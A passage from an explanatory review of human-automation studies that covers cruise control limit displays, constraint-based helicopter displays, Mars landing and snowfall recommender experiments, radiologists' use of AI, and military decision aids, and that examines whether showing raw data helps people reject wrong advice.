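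The evidence that drivers with the display took over earlier is weaker. Seppelt and Lee sorted all 163 times that drivers switched off the cruise control, by brake or by button, into eight clusters based on the cars' speeds, the distance between them and the driver's braking. The display had no significant overall effect on how these takeovers were distributed among the clusters (p = .610) or on the proportion that counted as safe (p = .172). In traffic, 34 of the 49 takeovers by drivers with the display fell into the unsafe clusters, compared with 31 of the 40 by drivers without it. The abstract's claim that drivers with the display disengaged the system proactively rests largely on one small cluster of early takeovers in traffic, nine by drivers with the display and two by drivers without it (p = .035).

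Part of the benefit may come from making distance easier to judge rather than from showing the automation's limits. People with the display also kept a more consistent distance when driving by hand, in traffic and in rain. Drivers are slow to notice gradual changes in the gap to the car ahead, and a shape that grows on the dashboard may make those changes easier to see. But the display did not make people brake significantly faster in traffic when they were driving by hand, so it probably did more than help them judge distance when the cruise control was on.

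### Results in rain

In rain, the display did not significantly change how drivers responded to failures. Most drivers avoided using the cruise control in the rain, so they experienced few failures, and the two groups together braked only 46 times. Many switched the system off with the button while they were still almost two seconds behind the car ahead. In one large cluster of these takeovers, the rain had reached, on average, only about a quarter of its maximum intensity.

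An earlier experiment without any display, reported by Seppelt, Lees and Lee in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, found the same caution. For a given loss of performance, its 16 drivers relied on a similar system less in rain than in traffic. Their greater reliance in traffic may have been reasonable. They had eight collisions there when driving by hand and none with the cruise control engaged, because even limited automatic braking gave them more time to react. In rain, the system brought no clear safety benefit.

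When the car ahead brakes hard, the driver sees the cause of the failure and can compare it with the growing triangle. Rain only makes a failure more likely. In a downpour, the radar may lose a car that is doing nothing unusual, or it may keep working, and the driver can't tell which by looking at the road. A display of radar trouble should therefore be more useful than one of braking demand, provided that people can read it.

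The display's sign of failure was hard to read because a frozen triangle looks much like one that is still because the cruise control is holding a steady distance. Seppelt and Lee also concluded that the fading colour masked the freezing, and suggested showing doubtful data at a lower resolution instead. Drivers had mostly switched the system off, so the experiment cannot show whether a clearer signal would have helped. It might have let them keep using the cruise control in light rain for as long as the radar worked.

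### Ecological interface design

Seppelt and Lee designed the display using ecological interface design, a method that Vicente and Rasmussen described in 1992 and that engineers have applied to complex systems such as process plants. Designers first identify the constraints on what is possible or allowed, such as how hard a car can brake or how low a pilot may fly. They then draw these constraints so that people can see them without calculating anything. The cruise control display combines three variables into one triangle, which a driver can react to without knowing the formulas. Displays designed this way leave the choice of action to the person, whereas advisory displays recommend one.

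The helicopter experiment that the National Academies cited compared the two approaches. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports detailed results that are less favourable to displaying constraints than the committee's summary. Eight pilots flew simulated routes around bad weather with three displays. The first was a plain map of the helicopter, its targets and the weather. The second added a single recommended route. The third added the area where a turn would be safe, with ellipses showing how much longer each turning point would make the route.

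The software behind the second and third displays had two weaknesses. It considered only routes with a single turn, so it missed a shorter path through a gap between two areas of bad weather. It also failed to take account of weather that appeared during the flight, although this weather did show up on all three maps. The researchers counted how often pilots chose the best route anyway:

| Display | Gap between weather areas | New weather | Total |
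|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Map with recommended route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Map with constraints | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

The pilots did no better with the constraints than with the plain map. The experiment is therefore evidence that a single recommendation can do harm, but it gives little reason to think that displaying constraints works better than a display with no advice. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only the difference for the gap was statistically significant.

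The new weather reveals more about input transparency. Pilots could see that the recommended route ran straight through it, and they knew the advice was wrong. Half of them still flew round the weather on the side the software had suggested, which was now the longer way, so the recommendation influenced them even after they had detected the error. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the recommended route, still visible on the map, primed them to look for the nearest workable alternative. The pilots liked the display with the recommended route best, even in bad weather that made its advice useless. Some found the constraint display hard to learn and said it gave them too much to work out.

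*Design and evaluation of a constraint-based head-up display for helicopter obstacle avoidance* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2021) tested a display that showed 12 pilots the steepest climb their helicopter could manage. The added information had no significant effect on how well they flew over obstacles. In unexpected situations, they passed too close to the obstacle somewhat less often than with a basic display, but the difference could be due to chance.

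### Continuous display or warning

Instead of displaying the system's limits continuously, a car could warn the driver only when the system fails. Supporters of this approach, known as display by exception, argue that continuous information distracts people from the road. Seppelt and Lee reply that drivers who watch the system in ordinary conditions learn what to expect of it and can act before it fails. They also cite a finding by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) that people rely on an automated aid more appropriately when they know why it might err. A warning also works only if the system detects the problem, and the system on flight 1951 did not detect it.

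The restaurant questions provide some evidence on whether the display distracted drivers. In rain, drivers with the display took 2.9 seconds to respond, against 4.1 seconds for those without it (p = .033). In traffic, the times were 3.2 and 4.5 seconds (p = .059). Accuracy did not differ significantly. The display seems to have left drivers with more attention to spare. But the questions were spoken, so a driver who looked at the dashboard for too long could still have answered them promptly.

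The 2006 experiment did not include warnings, so it could not compare them with a continuous display. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, made that comparison with 48 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with continuous information relied on the cruise control more appropriately than those with warnings, responded to failures proactively more often and understood the system better. In a second experiment, a combined visual and auditory display worked better than either kind alone. Sound may reduce the need to look away from the road. The first comparison supports continuous information over warnings alone, but a car can provide both, with the warning as a fallback for a driver who isn't looking.

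In the doctoral dissertation *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) argues that a continuous display can convey the automation's purpose, process and performance together, which are the three bases of trust that Lee and See set out in 2004. A warning at the moment of failure conveys mainly that performance has broken down.

Both approaches have to work on real roads, where drivers may go months without seeing the system fail. Drivers in the 2006 experiment could meet dozens of failures in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee think their experiment may therefore understate the benefit, because people tend to overlook the failures of a system that has long worked well. But drivers may also stop looking at a display they almost never need.

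### What drivers know about their cars

Many drivers have a poor grasp of what these systems cannot do. In a study of early adopters published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, only two participants knew that the adaptive cruise control in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

Some owners do not know they have the system. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent models with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. About 17% wrongly believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% that it had no lane keeping assistance. Owners who were both right and confident often said they had used the system before, the car gave clear feedback or a dealer had explained it. These associations may not be causal, because people interested in the technology may both use it more and remember it better.

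Clearer dashboard graphics do not necessarily help. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, showed each of 1,080 people one of 45 dashboard designs for a car that assists with both speed and steering. All had experience with such cars. Different graphics for the cruise control and lane keeping had no significant effect on whether people thought the car or the driver was in control. A reminder to keep both hands on the wheel worked better. Of those who saw an icon and a written instruction, 94.4% knew they had to do so, compared with 87.8% of those who saw only the icon and 82.5% of those who saw no reminder. The 82.5% seems rather low, because the questionnaire had told everyone the rule at the start.

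This suggests that words convey a fixed rule well. However, the respondents looked at pictures and answered questions, and none of the designs showed a system approaching a limit. The study therefore does not contradict the simulator results, in which a moving display helped people react to something that changed from second to second.

Training can also improve knowledge. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers with no experience of these systems into three groups. One read extracts from owners' manuals, one studied a short illustrated guide on a tablet and one practised in a simulator. The training covered limits much like those in Seppelt and Lee's experiment. One warning was that cruise control may not brake hard enough if the car ahead stops quickly. Another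 gave both a dependency and a constraint: lane keeping relies on cameras, which may not pick up the lane markings in fog.

The illustrated guide improved people's understanding of the limits most. Those who had studied it also switched on the two systems on the road about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manuals. Zhang and colleagues consider this safer engagement, since the same drivers were better at recognising when they needed to take control. But the study mainly measured quiz scores and how often and for how long people used the systems, which don't show whether a driver would brake in time when the cruise control could not.

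Zhang and colleagues review earlier studies that give reasons for caution. One comparison of manuals with multimedia training found small gains in knowledge and almost no change in behaviour. In another, training that emphasised what a system could do made people overconfident, even though the information was accurate. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) found that drivers tended to forget limits they had not encountered. A continuous display might counter this, because drivers would see the shape move towards the dashed lines whenever traffic slowed. Seppelt and Lee's first experiment lasted about two and a half hours per driver, which is too short to show whether it does.

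## Raw data beside the advice: a Mars landing and a snowfall forecast

A driver using cruise control can judge the traffic by looking at the road, but someone deciding whether to follow software's recommendation may see none of the data behind it. Two experiments showed people that data and measured how often they followed good and bad advice. In a simulated Mars landing, people who saw the data rejected more of the wrong advice. In a task about closing a school for snow, people liked having the data and trusted the forecasts more, but did not make more correct decisions.

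### The Mars landing task

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people to play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who must decide whether to land a probe or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" gave them advice that the researchers had scripted. The experiment had two phases with 90 participants each. All were novices recruited online, and each judged ten landings with no time limit.

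About two-thirds of them began with three screens of data, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some also had to answer a simple question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Everyone in these groups then said whether conditions were risky or safe, and the computer gave its verdict, which was always correct. The other participants skipped this stage.

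All participants then saw six charts of the proposed landing, covering measures such as speed, heating and acceleration. Shading marked the safe, risky and dangerous values. Participants chose to land or abort, saw the computer's recommendation, and could then change their minds.

In phase one the computer's recommendation was always right. In phase two it was right in 60% of landings and failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal. The computer supposedly based its advice on the same satellite, storm and entry data, so showing that data was a form of input transparency.

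### Results with a perfect and an imperfect adviser

| Effect of showing the data | Phase one: always right | Phase two: 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before seeing the advice | Rose (p = .0001) | No significant change (p = .213) |
| Final agreement, all landings | No significant change | No significant change (p = .081) |
| Final agreement with wrong advice | Not applicable | Fell (p = .0006) |
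| Trust in the computer's capabilities | No clear change | No significant change (p = .476) |

In phase one, the computer was always right. Before seeing its advice, people without the data chose the same answer as the computer in 60–85% of landings, while people with the data did so in 80–95%, so the data made them more accurate. But after the computer revealed its recommendation, average agreement was around 90% in every group, because people without the data changed their answers more often. Since the advice was always correct, they could do just as well by following it.

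The data mattered more in phase two. Final agreement with wrong advice fell significantly (F(2, 82) = 8.115), towards 40% in the groups that had the data, while agreement with right advice rose towards 100%. Participants seem to have been telling right advice from wrong, not just distrusting the computer more, although the researchers ran a separate test only for the wrong advice. Even at 40%, a participant would accept one or two of the four wrong recommendations.

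The result for wrong advice is more informative than overall agreement. Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% as the ideal rate of agreement with an adviser that is right 60% of the time, but someone who agreed at random in 60% of landings would also reach it, and would make the right choice in only about half of the landings.

In phase two, people who had the data also reported more effort and mental demand, and did not rate their own performance significantly higher. The paper's abstract says the technique accurately calibrated trust, but the trust ratings give little support for this, and the discussion section says the data did not affect trust.

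### Did people learn where the adviser fails?

The researchers conclude that the data helped people find the computer's "error boundary", the conditions in which it fails. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version, likewise says in its abstract that participants could pinpoint the limits of the computer's capabilities. If so, people worked out an operating limit for themselves by looking at the inputs.

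A simpler explanation for the same results is that the data improve people's own judgement of the task, as phase one showed. Suppose a participant sees a dust storm over the landing site, finds the charts worrying and decides to abort. If the computer then recommends landing and she sticks to her answer, she has rejected wrong advice because she judged the landing correctly. She may not know that the computer tends to fail in storms.

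People also tend to keep an answer once they have given it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they rejected its advice in 80% of cases where it was wrong and 66% of cases where it was right, so the 80% figure alone overstates how well they detected errors. Anything that makes first answers more accurate should therefore reduce agreement with wrong advice, whatever people know about the adviser.

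The 2023 paper reports no test of whether people would doubt the computer in a storm when they couldn't judge the landing unaided, or whether they could predict which landings it would get wrong. Someone who had learned the boundary would be able to do both. The paper also doesn't show whether people with the data had already chosen correctly in the four bad landings before they saw the advice, because it separates right from wrong advice only for the final answers.

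The groups with the data also had another advantage, because the computer correctly showed them whether conditions were risky before it made its recommendation. The researchers said that its errors were all risky and that they had designed them so that novices could detect them. If the computer described conditions as risky and then recommended landing, a participant could spot the contradiction without understanding satellites or entry angles. Operators seldom get a consistently correct risk assessment from a system that is failing.

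A follow-up, Srivastava and Feigh's *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), supports the researchers' claim more directly. It used data from 180 participants to compare showing people the same information with giving them one-sentence explanations, each of which cited two or three of the charts as the reason for the advice. Final agreement was equivalent, but people who saw the data relied less on wrong advice and were better at identifying the conditions in which the computer erred. However, the results for people with only the data, and for those with neither aid, came from the earlier experiments, so the follow-up does not repeat the original finding with new people.

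### The snowfall task

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Short (2026) gave students a more familiar decision, whether to close a school because of snow. They had to close it if at least six inches would fall the next day. Each student received ten forecasts from each of two fictitious services. One service gave only a predicted number of inches, while the other also showed data. Following either service would lead to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Nobody told the students these figures, so they had to judge reliability from experience.

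The data consisted of four cues. Icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure were red if they pointed to heavy snow and black if they pointed to light snow. A map showed the school, the storm and the wind direction, from which students could work out whether the storm would reach the school. Short created the pictures according to this rule:

| Cues pointing to heavy snow | Snowfall |
|---|---|
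| 1 | 2–4 inches |
| 2 | 4–6 inches |
| 3 | 6–8 inches |
| 4 | 8–10 inches |

Students had a key to the icons but did not know the rule. Every forecast that implied the wrong decision was off by two inches.

Short ran two experiments, with 208 and 163 students, that differed only in what the data matched. In experiment 1, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. These errors represented the unpredictability of the weather. In experiment 2, the data agreed with the snow that would actually fall, so a wrong forecast meant that the service had miscalculated.

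### One storm under two rules

Suppose a service predicts 5 inches of snow and 7 inches fall. The forecast implies that the school should stay open, but the right decision is to close it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the data match | The forecast of 5 inches | The actual 7 inches |
| Cues pointing to heavy snow | Two | Three |
| Snowfall implied by the rule | 4–6 inches | 6–8 inches |
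| Decision of a student who knows the rule | Keeps the school open (wrong) | Closes the school (right) |

In experiment 1, studying the cues more carefully would only make the student more confident in the wrong decision. The cues appear to confirm the forecast, but they aren't independent evidence, because the service supposedly based its forecast on them. In experiment 2, the student can catch the error only by knowing that three cues mean more than 5 inches. A student who knows only that red means more snow may see three warning signs beside a forecast of 5 inches and notice no conflict.

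Operators can therefore use raw data to detect mistakes a system makes in processing its inputs. They can also detect a faulty input if the value looks odd or another source contradicts it, as the second altimeter did on flight 1951. But they cannot use raw data to detect errors caused by something missing from the data, such as a storm that changes course overnight. Operators of real systems usually won't know which kind of error to expect.

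Experiment 2 also gave disclosure an unusually good chance of helping, because its cues always matched the snowfall that followed. Real weather data would leave even an expert unsure.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Students rated their trust on a six-point scale when they saw each forecast, when they learned how much snow had fallen, and after all ten forecasts from a service. Short measured reliance by how often students' decisions matched the forecast, and accuracy by how often those decisions matched the snowfall.

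| Effect of showing the data | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on seeing a forecast | Rose (p < .001) | Rose (p < .001) |
| Trust after ten forecasts | No significant change (p = .41) | Rose (p < .001), mainly for the 70% reliable service |
| Reliance | No significant change (p = .82) | Fell (p < .001), mainly for the 70% reliable service |
| Accuracy | Fell (p < .001) | No significant change (p = .29) |

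In experiment 1, students trusted each forecast more when it came with data, even though the data could not reveal any errors. Perhaps they took the agreement between the data and the forecast as confirmation. The effect did not last. After ten forecasts, their ratings were about the same with and without the data.

In experiment 2, students trusted the service more when it showed its data, but followed its advice less. These results are compatible because the screen showed both the predicted number and the cues when students first rated their trust. Short suggests that they trusted the cues more and the number less. From the trust ratings alone, a researcher would probably have expected reliance to rise.

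In experiment 2, students followed the 70% reliable service about 82% of the time, so they had reason to question it more. Seeing the data led them to override it more often but did not make them significantly more accurate. The extra overrides seem to have introduced about as many errors as they corrected, so students relied on the service less without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

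*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with other AI advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was right in about two-thirds of those trials. Richer displays changed how often participants followed correct advice but did not detectably change how often they overrode wrong advice.

Students using the 90% reliable service had little to gain from the data. Only one of its ten forecasts led to the wrong decision, so a single needless override would cancel the benefit of catching it. In both experiments, these students did significantly worse than if they had always followed the service, whether or not they saw the data. They also overestimated its error rate, at 16% in experiment 1 and 18% in experiment 2. Students using the 70% reliable service estimated its error rate quite accurately, at about 32%.

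### A problem with the six-inch forecasts

The thesis does not discuss another possible explanation for the accuracy results. Students were especially reluctant to follow a forecast of exactly six inches, since slightly less snow would mean keeping the school open. But the services with and without data did not issue the same forecasts. Short's list of trials shows that forecasts of exactly six inches were more often wrong when they came from services without data.

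Imagine a student who never looks at the data, keeps the school open whenever the forecast is exactly six inches, and otherwise does what the forecast implies. The list of trials gives these scores out of ten:

| Service | Always following the forecast | Keeping the school open at exactly six inches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, no data | 9 | 9 |
| 90% reliable, with data | 9 | 7 |
| 70% reliable, no data | 7 | 8 |
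| 70% reliable, with data | 7 | 7 |

This student never looks at the data, yet scores one or two points lower with the services that show it. Not all real students behaved this way, but those who tended to would have made the data look harmful. The choice of forecasts may therefore explain some or even all of the fall in accuracy in experiment 1.

Experiment 2 used the same forecasts, so they may have hidden a real benefit there. Comparing the two experiments partly avoids this problem. Short found that accuracy was higher in the experiment where the data could expose errors, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .07), so this is only weak evidence that such data helped. To settle the question, an experiment would have to show each list of forecasts with data to half the students and without data to the rest.

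### Why the data helped more on Mars

The Mars data were easier to connect to the decision than the snowfall data. Even a novice can see why a dust storm might endanger a landing, and the computer showed participants whether the conditions added up to a risk. The snowfall cues indicated more or less snow, but the decision depended on a precise number of inches. Two red cues could mean four inches or six, which call for opposite decisions.

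Common sense could also mislead students about the cues, because Short's rule gives the wind no more weight than humidity. The other three cues could still mean six to eight inches of snow at the school when the wind is carrying the storm away from it, though a student might reasonably expect little. Several students said they found the data confusing or did not understand them, which Short lists as a limitation of the study.

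A designer could fix this by printing the forecast alongside the range that the cues imply. Students in experiment 2 would then only have to compare the forecast with that range. But the range would be a second forecast, and it would help only if its calculation did not share the first one's mistake.

Training also differed. The Mars participants watched instructional videos and completed six practice landings. Only those who reached a set standard could continue, so their results describe people who had already shown they could do the task. Short's students read instructions and did two practice trials, only one of which included data. They found out after each decision how much snow had fallen, so they could in principle have learned the rule. But each student saw only ten forecasts with data, and in experiment 2 the data conflicted with just one or three of them.

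The adviser was wrong more often in the Mars task than in the snowfall task, and its errors followed a pattern. Four in ten of its recommendations were wrong, and all of the wrong ones came in particular weather. Overriding the computer in that weather would correct mistakes without rejecting much good advice. Short's wrong forecasts were close to the six-inch line but otherwise had no pattern for students to learn. Short expected the data to matter most with the less reliable service, as Gegoff and colleagues (2024) had found in another task, but only the final trust ratings in experiment 2 clearly supported this.

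The order of events may also have mattered. Participants in the Mars task studied the data and committed to an answer before the computer gave its advice. Short's students saw the forecast and the data together, then made their decision on the next screen, which repeated the forecast but left them to remember the data.

Srivastava and colleagues present their technique as a way of ordering information, but they did not vary the order. Participants without the data also had to answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment tested the effect of having the data and cannot show how much the order added.

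### Seeing the data before the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) directly varied when radiologists saw an AI's conclusions. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions alongside the image. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's conclusions, and could then revise it.

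When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its conclusions from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For findings on which experts could be expected to agree, the two groups had these accuracies:

| | AI shown with the image | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

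Answering first made radiologists agree with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. The study was too small to detect a difference of one percentage point, but answering first seems to have mostly changed how much radiologists relied on the AI and done little to help them tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

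Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, and those 70 were about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Keeping a first answer helps when it is right and the advice is wrong, but it also means ignoring good advice. In the Mars task, people who saw the data gave better first answers, so they had more reason to keep them.

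The order had little effect on findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the critical findings that the AI flagged if they saw its conclusions from the start, and 65% if they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest radiologists may have put more effort into the critical diagnoses. Answering first did not measurably lengthen the reviews, although review times varied widely.

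Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a larger effect in online shopping. They showed 278 people AI summaries of product reviews, along with some reviews of the same products, and varied which came first. A summary shifted people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they saw it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 if they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Since there was no correct opinion of a product, the experiment measured influence, not accuracy. It still suggests that a summary sways people less if they look at the underlying material first.

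A stricter way to protect people's judgement is never to show them the advice. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person makes the decision when the two disagree. The simulation combined answers that people had given without AI help. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

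That procedure was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than a person who had seen the advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and the second person was far more willing to side with a right answer than someone who had already disagreed with it. Where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, the procedure with the higher overall accuracy may be the wrong choice.

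### Preference without better accuracy

In Short's second experiment, about 84% of students preferred the service that showed its data, and 80% made only positive comments about the extra information. In experiment 1, where the data could not expose errors, 78% still preferred having them. People may reasonably want to know what a forecast is based on, and an operator who likes a display may be more willing to use it. But a customer survey would have shown a preference for the data in both experiments, without revealing that students made no better decisions with them.

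People may also misjudge what influences them. Participants in the shopping experiment generally ranked the reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had changed their opinion more. The veterinary radiologists rated the AI as more useful when they saw its conclusions from the start, but they also agreed more with its mistakes when they did.

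## Military and nuclear decision aids

In Short's snowfall study, students who could see the data overrode a less reliable forecast more often but were no more accurate. Military researchers have run many experiments on the same question, because armed forces want one person to supervise several uncrewed vehicles with help from software that recommends plans. Several counted responses to right and wrong advice separately, and in most of these, people with a fuller display accepted more of the right advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice. Experiments with licensed nuclear operators are rarer. Those operators did better with displays of what individual automatic components were doing, but not with displays of an automated agent that ran the whole plant.

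### Knowing why an aid might err

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people search for camouflaged soldiers with an imperfect aid and told some of them why it might err. Knowing this would make reliance more appropriate only if people then followed the aid more where it is better than they are and less where it is worse. Seppelt and Lee cited the study in support of their cruise control display.

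But people who know why an aid makes mistakes can also excuse those mistakes and go back to trusting it, whether or not it deserves trust. The extra reliance would then improve decisions if the aid is good and worsen them if it is poor.

### What operators of uncrewed vehicles see

Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people defend a military base with vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. A software agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best one. Stowers and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment. Both used displays based on the SAT model, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe in their review of the field:

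| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The basic plan |
| Levels 1 and 2 | The plan and the agent's reasons for recommending it |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | The plan, the reasons, the projected outcome and the uncertainty about it |

The designers conveyed this information with text boxes, colours, faded icons and a sprocket-shaped graphic. The uncertainty could concern the surroundings, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives the example of a warning that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed is uncertain.

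Mercado's participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones when they saw more levels of transparency. This is the best result for transparency among the vehicle experiments, and Stowers and colleagues also found more correct responses. But each level included everything in the levels below it. A warning about fog, which is close to an operating constraint, appeared with a forecast and a list of reasons, so its separate effect is unknown.

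A later task comes closer to testing input transparency alone. In experiments at the University of Western Australia, participants chose between two vehicles for each mission based on time to destination, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover them. Each criterion had a percentage weight, and the better vehicle was the one that won on criteria making up most of the total weight. Thunderstorms and other hazards on a vehicle's path changed its values. Software called the Recommender did these calculations and presented its choice as Plan A and the other vehicle as Plan B.

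In an invented mission, time and discoverability each carry 45% of the weight, and fuel carries 10%. Vehicle 1 is quicker and vehicle 2 is harder to discover, so the choice depends on fuel. Vehicle 1 would use 30 units of fuel and vehicle 2 would use 34, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 10, which makes vehicle 2 the right choice. If the Recommender doesn't account for the storm, it will recommend vehicle 1.

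In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), people with "medium" transparency would see fuel bars of 30 and 34 and a table marking vehicle 1 as better. With "high" transparency, they would also see a symbol above each bar for every hazard the Recommender had taken into account, and the number it had added or subtracted. Vehicle 1's bar would have no storm symbol, although the map showed a storm on the vehicle's path. The researchers classed this extra information as a projection, level 3 of the SAT model, but in practice it showed which inputs the Recommender had used and what value it had given each.

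### Advice that is right 65% or 90% of the time

Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people, mostly students, 120 missions each, after they had practised 20 missions by hand. Half had medium transparency and half had high. Within each half, the Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Participants knew only that it was "reasonably" or "highly" reliable. After every mission they learned whether its plan and its information had been correct.

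The Recommender counted as unreliable whenever its information was wrong, even if the error was too small to change the choice of vehicle. Participants therefore had to judge both which plan was better and whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A correct acceptance required getting both judgments right, while a correct rejection required only choosing Plan B when Plan A was wrong.

| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
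|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 88% | 94% |
| Correct rejections | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time per correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gain in correct acceptances came mainly from people using the less reliable Recommender. With medium transparency, they had fewer correct acceptances than people using the more reliable one, but with high transparency the difference disappeared. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the display let people judge each recommendation on its merits, so they no longer rejected good advice because the system had a poor record.

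The two-part scoring may account for some of the improvement. A participant who chose the right vehicle but missed a harmless error in the calculation did not score a correct acceptance, despite having followed good advice. The fuller display more or less directly answered the question about accuracy, so it may have helped people notice errors that made no difference to the plan. That would be real error detection, but it would not prevent a bad decision. Later experiments with the same task dropped the accuracy question and still found more correct acceptances, so the scoring cannot explain all of the improvement.

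Rejecting wrong plans is the more serious test. People with high transparency rejected 76% of wrong plans when the Recommender was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. People with medium transparency rejected 67% when it was 90% reliable. The fuller display therefore did not help people catch more of the more reliable system's rare mistakes than medium transparency did.

The drop from 76% to 65% is less certain than it looks. The reported significance (p = .02) corresponds to a one-sided test, and the interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant (p = .12). At 90% reliability, the Recommender's information was wrong on only 12 of the 120 missions, and some of those errors were harmless, so each person's score for correct rejections was based on only a few cases.

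### Better discrimination without catching more errors

Researchers in this field often put figures on sensitivity and the criterion, the two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

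- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A more negative *c* means that people lean further towards agreeing. Both figures can change without any change in how much wrong advice people catch, as these made-up figures show:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple display | 88% | 70% | 1.70 | −0.33 |
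| Fuller display | 92% | 70% | 1.93 | −0.44 |

With a system that is right on 75 missions out of 100, the operator with the fuller display makes three more correct decisions but still accepts seven or eight of the 25 wrong recommendations, as many as without it. A reader who saw only that sensitivity had improved might well assume that the operator had become better at catching the system's errors.

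The Western Australian results are similar. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of the group's experiments that compared low and high transparency. On average, high transparency increased correct acceptances, sensitivity and trust, made correct decisions faster, and lowered workload. It also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender, and it did not significantly change correct rejections. The researchers attribute the higher sensitivity to people accepting correct advice more often.

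Rejecting good advice less often is still a benefit, because such rejections waste fuel and time and could lead to deaths in a real operation. But it is not the benefit people usually have in mind when they put an operator in charge of catching a system's mistakes. It is also not guaranteed. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), discussed in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency led to fewer correct rejections and lower sensitivity.

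### Why the extra information did not expose more errors

In all the Western Australian experiments, the map showed the hazards at every level of transparency. People with the simpler display could check the advice by making the comparison themselves, as they had been trained to do. People with the fuller display could use the software's calculation instead, which saved time when the software was right. But when it was wrong, anyone who did this was checking the advice against a mistaken calculation.

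In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency reduced how much people verified the automation but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers count less verification as an advantage, along with faster decisions. That is reasonable if checking is work to be minimized. But if the operator is there to check, it's hard to see less checking as a success unless operators still catch the system's errors for some other reason. In the same experiment, people verified more and rejected more wrong advice on missions where a mistake had worse consequences.

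The display's design may have added to the problem. When the Recommender missed a hazard, the sign of the error was a missing symbol, and people tend to be worse at noticing what is absent than what is present. The display also drew a green outline round the bar of whichever vehicle the software rated better, so a wrong calculation drew attention to the wrong vehicle. None of the experiments compared this design with one that highlighted a hazard the software had left out, which would test more directly whether showing inputs can expose errors.

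*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only for participants with higher attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore the rest. Telling people to be careful does not seem to make up for lower attentional control. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message to take their time and check the display. Their use of the advice did not become more accurate, with or without the extra transparency.

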